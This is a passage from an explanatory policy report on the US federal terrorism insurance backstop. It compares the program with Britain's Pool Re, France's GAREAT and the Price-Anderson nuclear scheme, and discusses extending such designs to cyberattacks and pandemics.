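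Almost nobody has measured this effect. CBO found "little evidence" of how the program had changed owners' efforts to protect their buildings. Even without the program, insurers might struggle to offer accurate discounts, because they can't easily tell how much a barrier reduces the chance of an attack.

State rules weaken the incentive too. In 2006, the typical terrorism charge for workers' compensation was 2 cents per $100 of payroll, wherever in the state the employees worked. At that rate, a company with a $10 million payroll paid $2,000 whether its staff worked in a landmark tower or a small town. The federal guarantee didn't cause this uniform rate, and ending the guarantee would not by itself give the company a reason to move.

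Office vacancies in Chicago provide some indirect evidence of how the program affects where tenants locate. Torregrosa cites a study by Abadie and Dermisi, which found that the vacancy rate in and around three landmark buildings rose from 9 percent in early 2001 to 17.4 percent in early 2006. Elsewhere in the city it rose from 7 to 12.3 percent. The program was in force for more than three of those years, so cheap insurance did not stop tenants from leaving likely targets. They may have cared more about their employees' lives than about insurance costs. The figures don't show how many more would have left without the program, and a weak office market must explain part of the change because vacancies also rose sharply elsewhere.

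Less protection is not always worse for society. If guards at one tower lead terrorists to attack the next one instead, the first owner benefits but the city may be no better off. Other precautions make neighbors safer too, so owners left to themselves would spend too little on them. Torregrosa adds that companies benefit from being near one another, because they can exchange ideas and hire from the same pool of workers. A subsidy that keeps offices in city centers could preserve those benefits while increasing the damage from an attack. The case against the subsidy is stronger where it discourages measures such as better evacuation stairs, which save lives without sending attackers elsewhere.

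### The comparison with unplanned relief

The main reply to these criticisms is that the government would pay after a disaster anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "charity hazard" for the loss of caution from expecting a government bailout. If politicians can't credibly refuse to help, owners would expect relief even without the program, rather than bear their own losses, and they wouldn't have to pay for insurance or meet any conditions beforehand.

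Congress's response to September 11 makes this plausible. Eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash, offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees and limited their liability. It also created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead. Most recipients had to give up their right to sue the airlines. The fund subtracted life insurance payments from its awards, so a family whose relative had bought life insurance received less from the government. Torregrosa puts total federal disaster assistance after the attacks at $25 billion to $33 billion, possibly more.

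By comparison, the terrorism insurance program sets most of its terms in advance, makes insurers pay first and requires the government to recover much of its money. These are advantages over relief that Congress designs in eleven days, provided the program replaces some of that relief.

September 11 is weak evidence that Congress would pay for uninsured losses after an attack. Most businesses had terrorism cover at the time, and insurers paid about $36 billion in 2006 dollars, yet the government still spent almost as much. Much of its aid went to losses that the program would not cover, such as the airlines' lost business after the government grounded their planes. The airline rescue did not establish that Congress would also rebuild an uninsured office tower.

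Hurricane Katrina provides some support for the reply. CBO projected that spending and tax relief after the 2005 hurricanes, mainly Katrina, would add about $125 billion to the deficit over five years, about three times Katrina's insured losses of $41.8 billion. Federal aid after September 11 was less than the insured losses. Aid may therefore be lower where more people have insurance, but the disasters were very different. The hurricanes destroyed homes and public infrastructure across a whole region, while the worst damage on September 11 was to a small area of commercial buildings.

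Supporters who reply that political pressure makes relief inevitable after an attack can't assume that Congress would leave the surcharges in place, because the same pressure may make politicians unwilling to tax businesses. CBO doubted that politicians would readily impose large surcharges on all commercial policyholders in a weak economy, especially on those without terrorism cover. If the government is likely to recover less of its money, the subsidy is larger.

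### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The Treasury may already have some of the data needed to test for moral hazard among insurers. From 2016 to 2020, insurers' co-payment rose from 16 to 20 percent. This increased the cost of further concentration for insurers whose possible losses already exceeded their deductibles, but not for those whose losses would stay below their deductibles. If the guarantee encourages concentration, the first group should have reduced its exposure in city centers more than the second. The Treasury began its annual data call during those years, and it asks larger insurers about their biggest concentrations.

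For property owners, researchers could compare security spending at similar buildings before and after their policies gained or lost the federal share. They would need to account for owners who changed policies because their risk had changed.

It is harder to test whether the program replaces disaster relief. Researchers would have to compare federal aid to businesses after disasters with similar total damage but different insured shares. If aid fell by nearly a dollar for each extra dollar of insured damage, the guarantee would mostly replace money the government would have spent anyway. If aid hardly changed, taxpayers would be exposed to the cost of both the guarantee and the relief.

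## How do other government schemes share risks that insurers avoid?

British insurers have paid in advance for terrorism reinsurance since 1993, and their payments have built up a large fund. The United States requires nuclear reactor owners to buy accident insurance and would bill all of them after a large accident. Both schemes are older than the US terrorism program and have paid claims, so they give some idea of what charging in advance or a longer record can achieve.

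### Britain's terrorism fund

British insurers had plenty of recent claims when they stopped covering terrorism. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) was bombing British cities, and losses were "coming thick and fast," according to City AM's *Pool Re*. The bombing of London's Baltic Exchange in April 1992 finally led insurers to withdraw cover. Businesses in the major cities could no longer insure their buildings, so in 1993 the government set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by its member insurers. Britain's problem was mostly the size of the losses, whereas US insurers in 2001 also had almost no record of past losses.

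A British business that wants terrorism cover buys it from its ordinary insurer, which pays Pool Re for reinsurance. The scheme covers damage to commercial property in England, Scotland and Wales and the resulting loss of business. It also covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which most US policies exclude. The table shows who would pay for losses from an attack, and in what order, as of March 31, 2026, according to Pool Re (2026).

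| Who pays | Amount (£ billion) | Running total (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Member insurers | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pool Re's fund | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Buyers of a catastrophe bond | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Private reinsurers | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| The rest of Pool Re's fund | 6.99 | 10.74 |
| Past premiums that the British Treasury holds for Pool Re | 2.37 | 13.11 |
| Loan from the British Treasury | No limit | No limit |

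Pool Re renewed its private reinsurance with 65 companies in 2026, according to Artemis' *Pool Re completes renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement*. It also issued a second £100 million bond that April.

The British Treasury charges Pool Re for its guarantee, taking half of its premiums and a quarter of its surplus. This came to £233 million in the year to March 2026, and Pool Re spent another £52 million on private reinsurance. The two payments together exceeded the £267 million of premium revenue from members, so the fund grew only because its investments earned £494 million.

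The payments to the British Treasury also work partly like a deposit. If an attack used up Pool Re's fund, the Treasury would release the £2.37 billion it has collected since 2001 before making a loan. The taxpayer might not recover all of that loan, because Pool Re and the Treasury would have to agree on repayment, and the Treasury could lose its right to the money in some circumstances if their agreement ended.

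Pool Re used to reinsure each policy separately and set the underwriting rules, according to *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, a proposal for a similar cyberattack pool by BENS, a group of American business executives. Since April 2025, a single yearly contract has covered all of a member's terrorism policies. Pool Re pays the part of the member's total losses for the year that exceeds its retention, an amount the member helps to choose. A member with a £20 million retention that lost £12 million, £6 million and £10 million in three attacks in one year would recover £8 million.

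The change gives members more freedom to decide how much risk to take, as Pool Re (2025) said when it introduced the contract. Members have used that freedom to keep more risk, raising their combined retentions from £275 million to £452 million in April 2025 and to £536 million a year later.

Pool Re also limits customers' ability to insure only the buildings most at risk. WTW's *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), a survey by an insurance broker, describes an "all or nothing" rule, under which a company that buys Pool Re cover for a tower in the City of London must also buy it for its warehouses in the countryside. Without this rule, the pool would collect premiums mainly on likely targets and would have to charge much more for each.

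### Certification in Britain

The British Treasury decides whether an attack counts as terrorism, but a tribunal can overrule it in a dispute, according to Pool Re (2024). In the United States, no court can review the Treasury Secretary's decision.

Under guidance that the British Treasury updated in 2025, a single person can commit an act of terrorism but must be connected to an organization that uses force to influence or overthrow a government, according to Pool Re. The British definition is narrower in this respect than that of the US program, which dropped its similar requirement of a foreign connection in 2007.

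Britain has no minimum loss for certifying a terrorist attack, whereas the United States requires losses above $5 million. On March 23, 2026, attackers set fire to three ambulances at a synagogue in north London and damaged the building. The British Treasury certified the attack within three months, although the claim was too small for Pool Re to pay. Certification still mattered to the insurer because the loss counted toward its retention for the year. By contrast, US insurers and policyholders never received a certification decision on the Boston Marathon bombing.

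### Who buys the British cover?

About 95 percent of small and medium-sized British businesses have no terrorism cover, according to Pool Re. Its chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, said cost had been the main obstacle to buying it. In the United States, about three-quarters of commercial policies include terrorism cover. The difference gives some support to Americans who oppose an advance charge because they expect it would lead businesses to drop their cover.

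But price is probably only part of the explanation. Small British firms usually have to buy terrorism cover separately from their standard policy, and many owners don't realize they lack it. In April 2026, Pool Re began offering a discount to insurers that include the cover automatically at little or no extra cost. If take-up rises sharply, that would suggest that how insurers sell the cover matters at least as much as whether the government charges for its guarantee.

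### How US nuclear insurance works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The Act caps what reactor owners can owe the public after an accident and requires them to have money available up to that cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives the current terms in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

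The owner of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers. According to the pool, this is a lifetime limit for the site, so a claim permanently reduces the remaining coverage. The pool spreads the risk further by buying reinsurance. Around 2000, it kept a third of the exposure and passed the rest to insurers around the world, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional association.

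If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage to the public, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. For damage of L million dollars, the bill for each reactor, also in millions, is:

min((L − 500) ÷ 95, 158)

A $2.4 billion accident would therefore cost $20 million per reactor, whoever caused it. The owners would pay up to about $15 billion, plus up to another 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor, if a court found that claims might exceed the money available. With the $500 million of insurance, the maximum total is about $16.3 billion.

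Reactor owners do not set this money aside beforehand. After an accident, they would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion a year in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Collecting the full $15 billion would take more than six years, and victims might have to wait for part of it. Owners would also have to find the money at a time when regulators might be shutting down other reactors for inspection.

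Nobody has to pay for damage above the $16.3 billion limit. The Act commits Congress to consider further relief, but does not say where the money would come from. For reactors of less than 100 megawatts, the federal government itself promises up to $500 million within a total liability limit of $560 million, according to an older NRC document.

All ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant depends on the Price-Anderson scheme. A US Treasury scenario at Indian Point involves losses of $240.8 billion, about fifteen times the scheme's liability limit. The limit makes nuclear power cheaper for plant owners by leaving the public to bear the losses above it.

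The scheme's main test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They later settled a lawsuit over residents' economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003, and the total cost was about $71 million. No accident has required payments from the other reactor owners.

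### Compulsory terrorism cover in France

France avoids Britain's problem of low take-up by forbidding insurers to exclude terrorism from property policies. Customers can accept a lower limit for a small discount, but they can't drop the cover. Members of the French insurers' association must also pass every property risk above €20 million to a pool called GAREAT. About 95 percent of these risks are in the pool, according to WTW, so insurers have little opportunity to keep the safe buildings and pass on only the dangerous ones.

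GAREAT uses its premiums to buy private reinsurance and pay claims and expenses, then returns what is left to its members instead of building a fund. Its members would pay the first €500 million of losses on large properties. Bond investors and reinsurers would pay the next €2.3 billion, and the state's own reinsurer would pay everything above that. The French state would therefore have to pay at a much lower level of losses than the British Treasury, which would pay only after £13.1 billion from other sources had been used.

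GAREAT's losses have totaled only about €35 million since it began after September 11. The deadly attacks in Paris and Nice hardly affected it, because a separate public fund compensates people injured by terrorists and the families of those killed. A charge on property insurance pays for that fund too.

Germany let businesses choose whether to buy terrorism insurance. After September 11, its terrorism insurer, EXTREMUS, expected to collect at least €500 million a year in premiums. It collected just over €100 million in 2003, which remains its best year.

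Australia overrides terrorism exclusions in eligible commercial property policies once a minister declares a terrorist incident, whereas certification in Britain or the United States can take cover away. In March 2026 the Australian government declared an attempted bombing in Perth a terrorist incident, although it expected no insured losses, according to *Perth CBD incident on 26 January 2026* (2026), a notice from ARPC, the country's terrorism reinsurer.

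### One loss under three schemes

Suppose an event causes covered losses of $20 billion, or £20 billion in Britain. The figures for the US terrorism program come from the earlier example, in which every affected insurer exceeds its deductible and the deductibles total $10 billion. In the British case, members use up their full retentions, and the layers are those in place on March 31, 2026. In the nuclear case, the loss is harm to the public from an accident at a large plant, and a court approves the extra 5 percent charge.

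| | US terrorism program | Pool Re | Price-Anderson Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Affected insurers: $10 billion | Member insurers: £0.45 billion | Nuclear insurers: $0.5 billion |
| Pays second | US Treasury: $8 billion; affected insurers: $2 billion | Pool Re's fund, bond investors, reinsurers and past premiums: £12.7 billion | Owners of all reactors: $15.8 billion |
| Pays last | Commercial policyholders: $11.2 billion in surcharges, which repay the Treasury | British Treasury: £6.9 billion loan | Victims: $3.7 billion, unless Congress helps |

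British insurers would directly bear far less of the loss than American ones, but they and their customers would already have paid for most of the rest through premiums. The nuclear loss would leave some victims without full compensation, although the others would have been compensated without federal money.

American policyholders could repay the US Treasury within a few years, but the British loan would equal nearly 26 years of Pool Re's premiums at the current rate, even without interest. Pool Re would have to raise its prices sharply or ask for decades to repay, while also rebuilding its empty fund.

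None of the three schemes would need government money for a loss of 5 billion, provided that the same insurers shared the US loss in proportion to their deductibles. Pool Re would use part of its fund, and nuclear reactor owners would owe about $47 million per reactor.

### Did the fund or the claims record improve prices?

Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 attacks since 1993, so it has far more evidence about losses than the US program does. The largest payment was £262 million for a one-ton IRA bomb in Bishopsgate, in the City of London, in April 1993. WTW reports that the payments total between £1.7 billion and £1.9 billion after adjusting for inflation. That is nearly three times the original figure, so most of the money must have been paid in the scheme's early years.

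Those claims help estimate the damage a truck bomb does to office buildings, but they are of little use for estimating how often today's terrorists will attack. Gray said that attacks had shifted from large bombs toward attempts to kill people. Pool Re now bases its charges on each member's exposure and a model of possible attacks. It has consulted government, industry and academic experts about the attack scenarios and revised its estimates of how often they would occur. So after more than thirty years of claims, it still relies on expert judgment, as US insurers do.

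The growth of Pool Re's fund does not show that its prices are high enough, because a very large attack may not have happened yet. The fund holds £7.4 billion, about a third of 1 percent of the £2.3 trillion of property and business income that Pool Re reinsures.

Pool Re buys private reinsurance, so its accounts show what reinsurers charge to bear terrorism risk. Last year it spent £52 million on £2.75 billion of cover, or about 1.9 percent. At that price, ignoring expenses and the cost of capital, reinsurers would break even if they paid the full amount once every 53 years.

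That price still doesn't measure the danger. At the 2026 renewal, reinsurers cut their risk-adjusted price by 14 percent, around the time Britain raised its national threat level to "severe." The cut could make sense if the new threat came mainly from attacks too small to reach the reinsurers' layer. Or reinsurers may have had plenty of capital and been competing for business.

Other terrorism pools have even less loss data. Jörg Stapf, who runs EXTREMUS, told WTW that loss probabilities are "inherently unstable" because they depend on international politics. Australia's pool has never paid a terrorism claim, and on a minister's instructions it charges insurers 16 percent of their premium in the most densely populated postcodes and 2.6 percent in the least densely populated.

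Nuclear insurers have a more useful record, because they can combine the experience of many similar plants. In 2025, a site with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for $500 million of insurance. At that price, insurers would break even if each site had one full loss about every 455 years. If fifty sites had each operated for forty years without such a loss, those 2,000 site-years would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that a full loss happens less than once in about 670 years at each site.

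A similar calculation for terrorism would be much less reliable, because fifty cities may all have a quiet year for the same reason, a lack of capable terrorists, and so could not be counted as fifty separate pieces of evidence. Even for nuclear power, the calculation is of little use for accidents costing $16 billion or more. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this problem by charging reactor owners for those losses only after an accident. The US terrorism program's surcharges work in much the same way, and the British government can also promise an unlimited loan without estimating how often it will have to make it.

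### What each design gives up

Pool Re gives Britain a fund that is available before an attack, and the government earns a fee for guaranteeing the scheme. But policyholders pay every year for a disaster that may never happen, and the fund took decades to build. The Bishopsgate bomb exploded in the scheme's first year, when Pool Re had almost no savings. If the attack had been much larger, the government would have paid most of the cost.

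The Price-Anderson Act avoids the cost of holding a large fund and gives every reactor owner a financial reason to care about safety at other plants. It can do this because the government licenses every reactor and knows whom to bill. Terrorism has no similar small group of responsible companies, so the US program bills commercial policyholders instead. The drawbacks of the nuclear arrangement are slower payment and a limit on what victims can recover.

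France protects far more businesses by making the cover compulsory, but its government bears unlimited risk after only €2.8 billion of losses. The US program avoids charging in advance, but it therefore lacks the fee income and the money set aside that Britain has.

| | US terrorism program | Pool Re | Price-Anderson Act (large reactors) | GAREAT (large properties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance premium | None to the government | Yes, and the government takes a share | For the first $500 million only | Yes, but members get back what is left |
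| Compulsory cover | Insurers must offer it; most buyers may refuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who bears the middle layer | US Treasury and insurers, then commercial policyholders | Pool Re's fund and private reinsurers | Owners of all reactors | Private reinsurers and bond investors |
| Government limit | Its share of up to $100 billion of insured losses a year | Unlimited loan | No fixed commitment | Unlimited |
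| Actual claims | None | £634 million for 13 attacks | $151 million by about 2000 | About €33 million, including reserves |

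## Can the same design cover cyberattacks and pandemics?

A bomb or a reactor accident does most of its damage in one area, but a computer worm or an infectious disease can hurt businesses across the country in the same week, which makes the losses much harder to pool. The US terrorism program already covers some cyberattacks, and in 2020 a member of Congress proposed a close copy of it for pandemics.

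### Cyber policies in the existing program

Cyber insurance covers losses such as investigation costs after a break-in, data restoration, lost business and ransoms. For years it was unclear whether the program covered it, because some insurers reported their stand-alone cyber policies to regulators as professional liability insurance, which the Act excludes. In January 2016 state regulators created a separate category called cyber liability. That December, the Department of the Treasury's *Guidance Concerning Stand-alone Cyber Liability Insurance Policies* (2016) confirmed that policies in this category are eligible. Since April 2017, insurers have had to offer terrorism cover with each new or renewed cyber liability policy. Cyber cover inside a broader commercial policy also qualifies if that policy belongs to an eligible line of insurance.

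Eligibility therefore depends on both what a policy covers and how the insurer classifies it. Technology companies often buy policies that combine cyber cover with professional liability, and these may fall outside the program. The American Academy of Actuaries' *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury, warns that such companies may present the largest combined exposure to a cyber catastrophe. If malware spread through a software company's product, its customers' insurers might receive federal money while the company's own insurer received none.

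Cyber premium eligible for the program totaled $5.7 billion in 2025, down from $6.2 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The 2025 figure was less than 2 percent of all eligible premium. Insurers reported 11 percent of the cyber market as outside the program, probably an underestimate because some insurers don't have to report. All US cyber policies together cover at most $1.9 trillion, compared with $159 trillion of property limits in the eligible lines.

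GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) reports that 56 percent of policyholders with eligible cyber policies bought terrorism cover in 2020. The Federal Insurance Office finds that take-up is materially higher on cyber policies than across all eligible lines. The charge for terrorism cover on stand-alone cyber policies fell from 7 percent of the premium in 2023 to 3 percent in 2025, close to the usual charge on other commercial policies.

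Unlike terrorism insurers, cyber insurers have many claims to learn from. In 2025 they paid $139 million in ransoms on 2,198 claims, an average of about $63,000. But they have almost no record of an attack that hits a large part of the market at once.

### Why certification is uncertain

The Treasury Secretary would have to apply the same certification test to a cyberattack as to a bombing. In its 2016 guidance, the Treasury warned that a cyber event might not be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, and that it can't decide this in advance. A theft of customer records would probably fail the test. An attack on a pipeline might pass, but the criminals who attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 took a $4.4 million ransom and apparently wanted only money, so their attack would probably fail the requirement that an act be intended to coerce the public or the government.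 Naamane adds that damage to an American company's server overseas might not count as damage in the United States.

The 2017 NotPetya attack shows how a very costly cyberattack could fall outside the program's definition of terrorism. Russian-backed attackers hid malware in Ukrainian tax software, and it spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage. American companies suffered heavy losses, but the attackers' apparent target was Ukraine, so it would have been hard to conclude that they were trying to coerce the American public or government.

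The Treasury Secretary could certify an attack by a foreign government's hackers under the Act if it met the other conditions. The Act's definition of an act of terrorism excludes only acts in a war that Congress has declared. It does not require a finding that nongovernmental terrorists were responsible, although the actuaries describe the Act as requiring one.

Insurers could owe almost nothing for a cyberattack that the Secretary certifies, because their policies might exclude it. In May 2023 an appeals court ruled that a traditional war exclusion did not apply to NotPetya because the exclusion required military action, according to BENS, and insurers have increasingly limited their cyber policies since. Even before the ruling, an association of Lloyd's insurers had published exclusions written specifically for cyber war. Some policies also exclude failures of electricity or telecommunications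 networks. Insurers can keep these exclusions because terrorism cover only has to match the rest of the policy.

Identifying the attackers may take months, and the Secretary can hardly judge their motive without some idea of who they were. The actuaries want a standard for cyberattacks that doesn't depend on who the attackers were or why they acted. That standard would make payments more predictable, but the government would also share losses from ordinary crime.

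### Three modeled attacks

The Federal Insurance Office used a commercial model to estimate what a certified cyberattack might cost, running 10,000 simulations of each of three hypothetical events. For the simulations, it built artificial groups of policies from the premiums, limits and customer sizes that insurers had reported for 2024.

In the first event, attackers break into a leading email service, encrypt the data of selected customers and demand ransoms. In the second, attackers revoke huge numbers of the digital certificates that computers use to recognize one another, so websites and remote connections fail. In the third, a worm spreads by itself through a flaw in an operating system and encrypts hard drives.

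| | Email ransomware | Revoked certificates | Operating system worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 23 small | 13 larger | 61 of both kinds |
| Policies | 297,566 | 299,092 | 2,045,732 |
| Yearly cyber premium | $338 million | $2.66 billion | $4.17 billion |
| Total policy limits | $173 billion | $1.18 trillion | $1.84 trillion |
| Average annual loss | $20.5 million | $117.8 million | $238.9 million |
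| Loss at a shorter interval | $51.6 million (1 in 20 years) | $1.6 billion (1 in 50 years) | $3.29 billion (1 in 100 years) |
| Loss at 1 in 1,000 years | Over $1.7 billion | $13.9 billion | $49.2 billion |
| Largest type of loss | Extortion, 50% | Lost business, 39% | Lost business, 53% |

The average loss from any one of these events is only 4 to 6 percent of the insurers' cyber premium, but the worst result for the worm equals almost twelve years of premium. As with a rare terrorist attack, the capital needed to cover the worst case would cost insurers far more than the expected loss.

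All three events could exceed the program's $200 million trigger, and the email attack could do so once every 20 to 50 years. The Treasury might still pay little, because an insurer's deductible depends on all its eligible premium, not just its cyber premium. Suppose an insurer earns $5 billion in eligible premium, including $300 million from cyber policies. Its deductible is $1 billion, so a cyberattack would have to cost it more than three years of cyber premium before it received any federal money. Even the $49.2 billion loss is smaller than the industry's combined deductibles of about $65 billion, so the federal payment would depend on how unevenly the loss was spread across insurers.

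These results come with probabilities, which the Treasury's yearly terrorism scenarios lack, but their accuracy depends on the commercial model that produced them. The office left out policy exclusions and private reinsurance and assumed that the Secretary would certify each attack. The certification assumption strongly affects the results. If only one worm in ten came from people trying to coerce the United States, an eligible loss of $3.29 billion would occur about once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100.

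### Two designs for a separate backstop

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, would avoid the problem of motive by creating a separate program. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025) argues that cyber insurers' main difficulty is correlated losses. A property insurer can spread its risk between Florida and Ohio, but three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate cloud computing. Reinsurers face the same problem whichever insurers they cover. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury, adds that AI models able to find software flaws could make losses more correlated, because attackers could use one newly found flaw against thousands of organizations.

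FDD's program would start paying when claims from a single incident reached a large share of the whole market's yearly premium. FDD suggests 50 percent, or about $4.6 billion based on the US market's $9.1 billion of premium in 2024. The government would then pay most of each insurer's losses above a set amount, up to a cap. FDD would leave catastrophes of $50 billion or more to Congress.

BENS, the group of business executives, focuses instead on cyberattacks that insurance policies now exclude as war. Its pool, modeled on Britain's Pool Re, would cover these attacks, particularly the resulting loss of business. FDD thinks that insurers can't price such attacks and that the government should either insure them directly or pay for the damage afterwards, as it might after a missile strike. But FDD would narrow the war exclusion to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary.

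| | Terrorism program | FDD proposal | BENS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Certified attacks, if the policy covers them | Attacks that cyber policies already cover | Attacks that policies exclude as war |
| Finding needed | The attack was terrorism | The claims came from one large incident | A large enough attack occurred |
| Who decides | Treasury Secretary | Board of cyber and insurance experts | Treasury |
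| Insurers' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Through a shared pool |
| Who pays in the end | Commercial policyholders and, for the largest losses, taxpayers | Buyers of cyber insurance | Insurers and their customers |
| Security standards | None | None, but insurers must share data | A federal framework as the minimum |

Both groups say taxpayers would get their money back, but FDD's foreword overstates this by describing the program as "at no risk to the taxpayer." FDD would place the surcharges only on cyber policies and cap them each year, which could make repayment slow. Suppose the government paid $20 billion after a worm. A 10 percent surcharge on $9.1 billion of premium would raise $910 million a year, so repayment would take 22 years, even without interest. The terrorism program can spread its surcharges over $327 billion of premium. FDD also recognizes that new insurers could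 stay out of a voluntary program and undercut those collecting the surcharge, and suggests making participation compulsory once the government has paid.

### Objections to a cyber backstop

Terrorism cover had nearly disappeared when Congress acted in 2002, whereas cyber insurance is widely available. The state regulators' association and two insurers' trade groups told the Treasury that the cyber market was still developing or that private solutions were emerging. Free federal reinsurance could replace private reinsurance that would otherwise grow.

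Recent prices support this objection. The actuaries report that the supply of cyber reinsurance is outpacing demand. The broker Gallagher Re reports that the risk-adjusted price of reinsurance that pays above a set loss fell by 32 percent in January 2026. A federal program would provide this kind of protection. Investors have also bought several cyber catastrophe bonds, including one that covers cloud outages, but almost none for terrorism.

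FDD's main evidence for a market failure is that cyberattacks cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, while US insurers' claims came to only about $3 billion in 2023. Much of this gap exists because companies buy little or no cyber insurance. A backstop for rare catastrophes would help close it only if cheaper capital led to much lower premiums. A better argument for acting early is that the cheap reinsurance available in 2026 may disappear after a worm causes $50 billion in losses, just as reinsurers stopped selling terrorism cover at the end of 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

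A backstop might also weaken the incentive to prevent attacks. Naamane suggests tying federal help to security requirements. FDD replies that insurers need to be free to discover which precautions work, and that careless insurers would lose money anyway. Software updates, separated networks and reliable backups protected companies against NotPetya and also protect against ordinary ransomware. An insurer that accepted badly defended customers would therefore go broke on everyday claims long before a catastrophe triggered federal aid.

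This reply works for poor security but not for concentration. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 well-defended companies that all depend on the same cloud provider. Its everyday claims are low, so the market rewards it, yet a single outage could produce 1,000 claims. Federal reinsurance would cover much of that loss and give the insurer less reason to look for customers who use other providers.

FDD's trigger also replaces disputes about motive with disputes about whether related attacks count as one event. WannaCry, a worm that infected about 300,000 computers in 2017, and NotPetya both relied partly on the same leaked hacking tool. If two such attacks each led to $3 billion of claims, they would reach a $4.6 billion trigger only if counted together. FDD doubts that a legal definition could settle such cases and leaves them to its board of experts. The board would probably know more about software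 than a Treasury Secretary, but insurers still couldn't be sure beforehand whether the government would pay.

BENS would consider only whether an attack was large enough and wouldn't require the government to reveal who was behind it. It says this follows the terrorism program, although that program also requires a finding about motive.

### What the Treasury has decided

In June 2022 the GAO recommended that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks warranted federal insurance. The Treasury asked for public comments that September and received 55. Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023) reported that by November 2023 the Treasury had reached a "tentative conclusion" that any federal response should focus on catastrophic risk. In March 2024 the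 Treasury said it had finished its initial assessment and would explore what form a response should take.

The Treasury has not settled on a federal insurance response to cyberattacks. As of April 2026, it had given the GAO no date for finishing its work on the question or reporting to Congress. FDD asked the Treasury to recommend a separate cyber program in its June 2026 report on terrorism insurance, but the Federal Insurance Office called only for further evaluation. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewing the terrorism program that September but described cyber risk as unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). The extension that Congress passed in December doesn't change how the program treats cyberattacks.

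### The pandemic bill of 2020

In the spring of 2020, state and local governments closed businesses across the country to slow the spread of COVID-19. Many owners had business interruption insurance, but it usually pays only when physical damage, such as from a fire, stops them from operating. Many policies also excluded viruses. Insurers had excluded this risk before the pandemic, and the Insurance Services Office had drafted a standard virus exclusion in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. Most American courts later sided with insurers.

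That May, Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act. It would have covered lost business and canceled events in future pandemics, and most of its structure came from the terrorism program.

| | Terrorism program | Pandemic bill |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary, but participants had to offer the cover |
| Program trigger | $200 million | $250 million |
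| Deductible | 20% of premium | 5% of premium |
| Federal share above it | 80% | 95% |
| Annual cap | $100 billion | $750 billion |

The government would have borne much more of the loss under the pandemic bill. If both deductibles applied to the same $1 billion of premium, the earlier insurer with a $500 million loss would pay $260 million under the terrorism program and $72.5 million under the bill.

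Insurers' trade groups still objected, because they thought private companies should not bear any pandemic risk. Insurers' 5 percent share of $750 billion would have been $37.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the inflation-adjusted cost of September 11, and they would have owed deductibles in addition. Three of the groups proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program instead. Businesses would buy protection in advance through insurers, but the federal government would carry the whole risk. When the government declared a viral emergency, businesses would receive up to 80 percent of their payroll and certain other expenses for three months. Payments could be quick because nobody would have to assess each company's lost profits, but they might not match the actual loss.

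Neither plan became law. Policyholder groups favored Maloney's approach, while most insurers refused to accept even a small share of the risk. The insurer Chubb suggested a compromise in which companies like itself would take a limited share. A House subcommittee held a hearing in November 2020, but Maloney's bill never reached a vote in the full House, and a new version in 2021 also failed.

Emergency aid probably reduced the pressure to pass the pandemic bill. Congress had already created the Paycheck Protection Program, which eventually lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans. The bill would not have covered the losses businesses were suffering at the time. The aid also gave businesses more reason to expect similar help next time without paying for insurance.

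### When nearly every policyholder loses

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, estimated in April 2020 that closures were costing businesses with 100 or fewer employees between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. All US property and casualty insurers together, including those that cover homes and cars, had a surplus of about $800 billion. Paying those losses would have used it up in two to three months. The relevant commercial property premiums were about $6 billion a month, so the losses from one month of closures equaled three and a half to six years of premiums.

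The association was fighting proposals to make insurers pay claims that their policies excluded, so it had reason to emphasize large numbers. Its estimate also covered all small businesses, including the many that had no interruption insurance. But even if the true figure were a quarter as large, losses from a year of closures would have nearly equaled or exceeded the industry's surplus.

Selling more policies wouldn't help because policyholders would all have losses at once, as in the earlier example of a fire that burned every owner's building. Insurers could try to save premiums between pandemics, but the next one might arrive before they had saved enough.

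The terrorism program's surcharges would work after a bombing in Manhattan because most of the country would still be doing business normally. After a pandemic, the surcharges would fall on businesses that had just suffered the same loss. A 3 percent surcharge on all the commercial premium in the terrorism program would also take about 71 years to recover $700 billion, excluding interest. In practice, taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the government would spread it over time by borrowing.

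### Which features carried over

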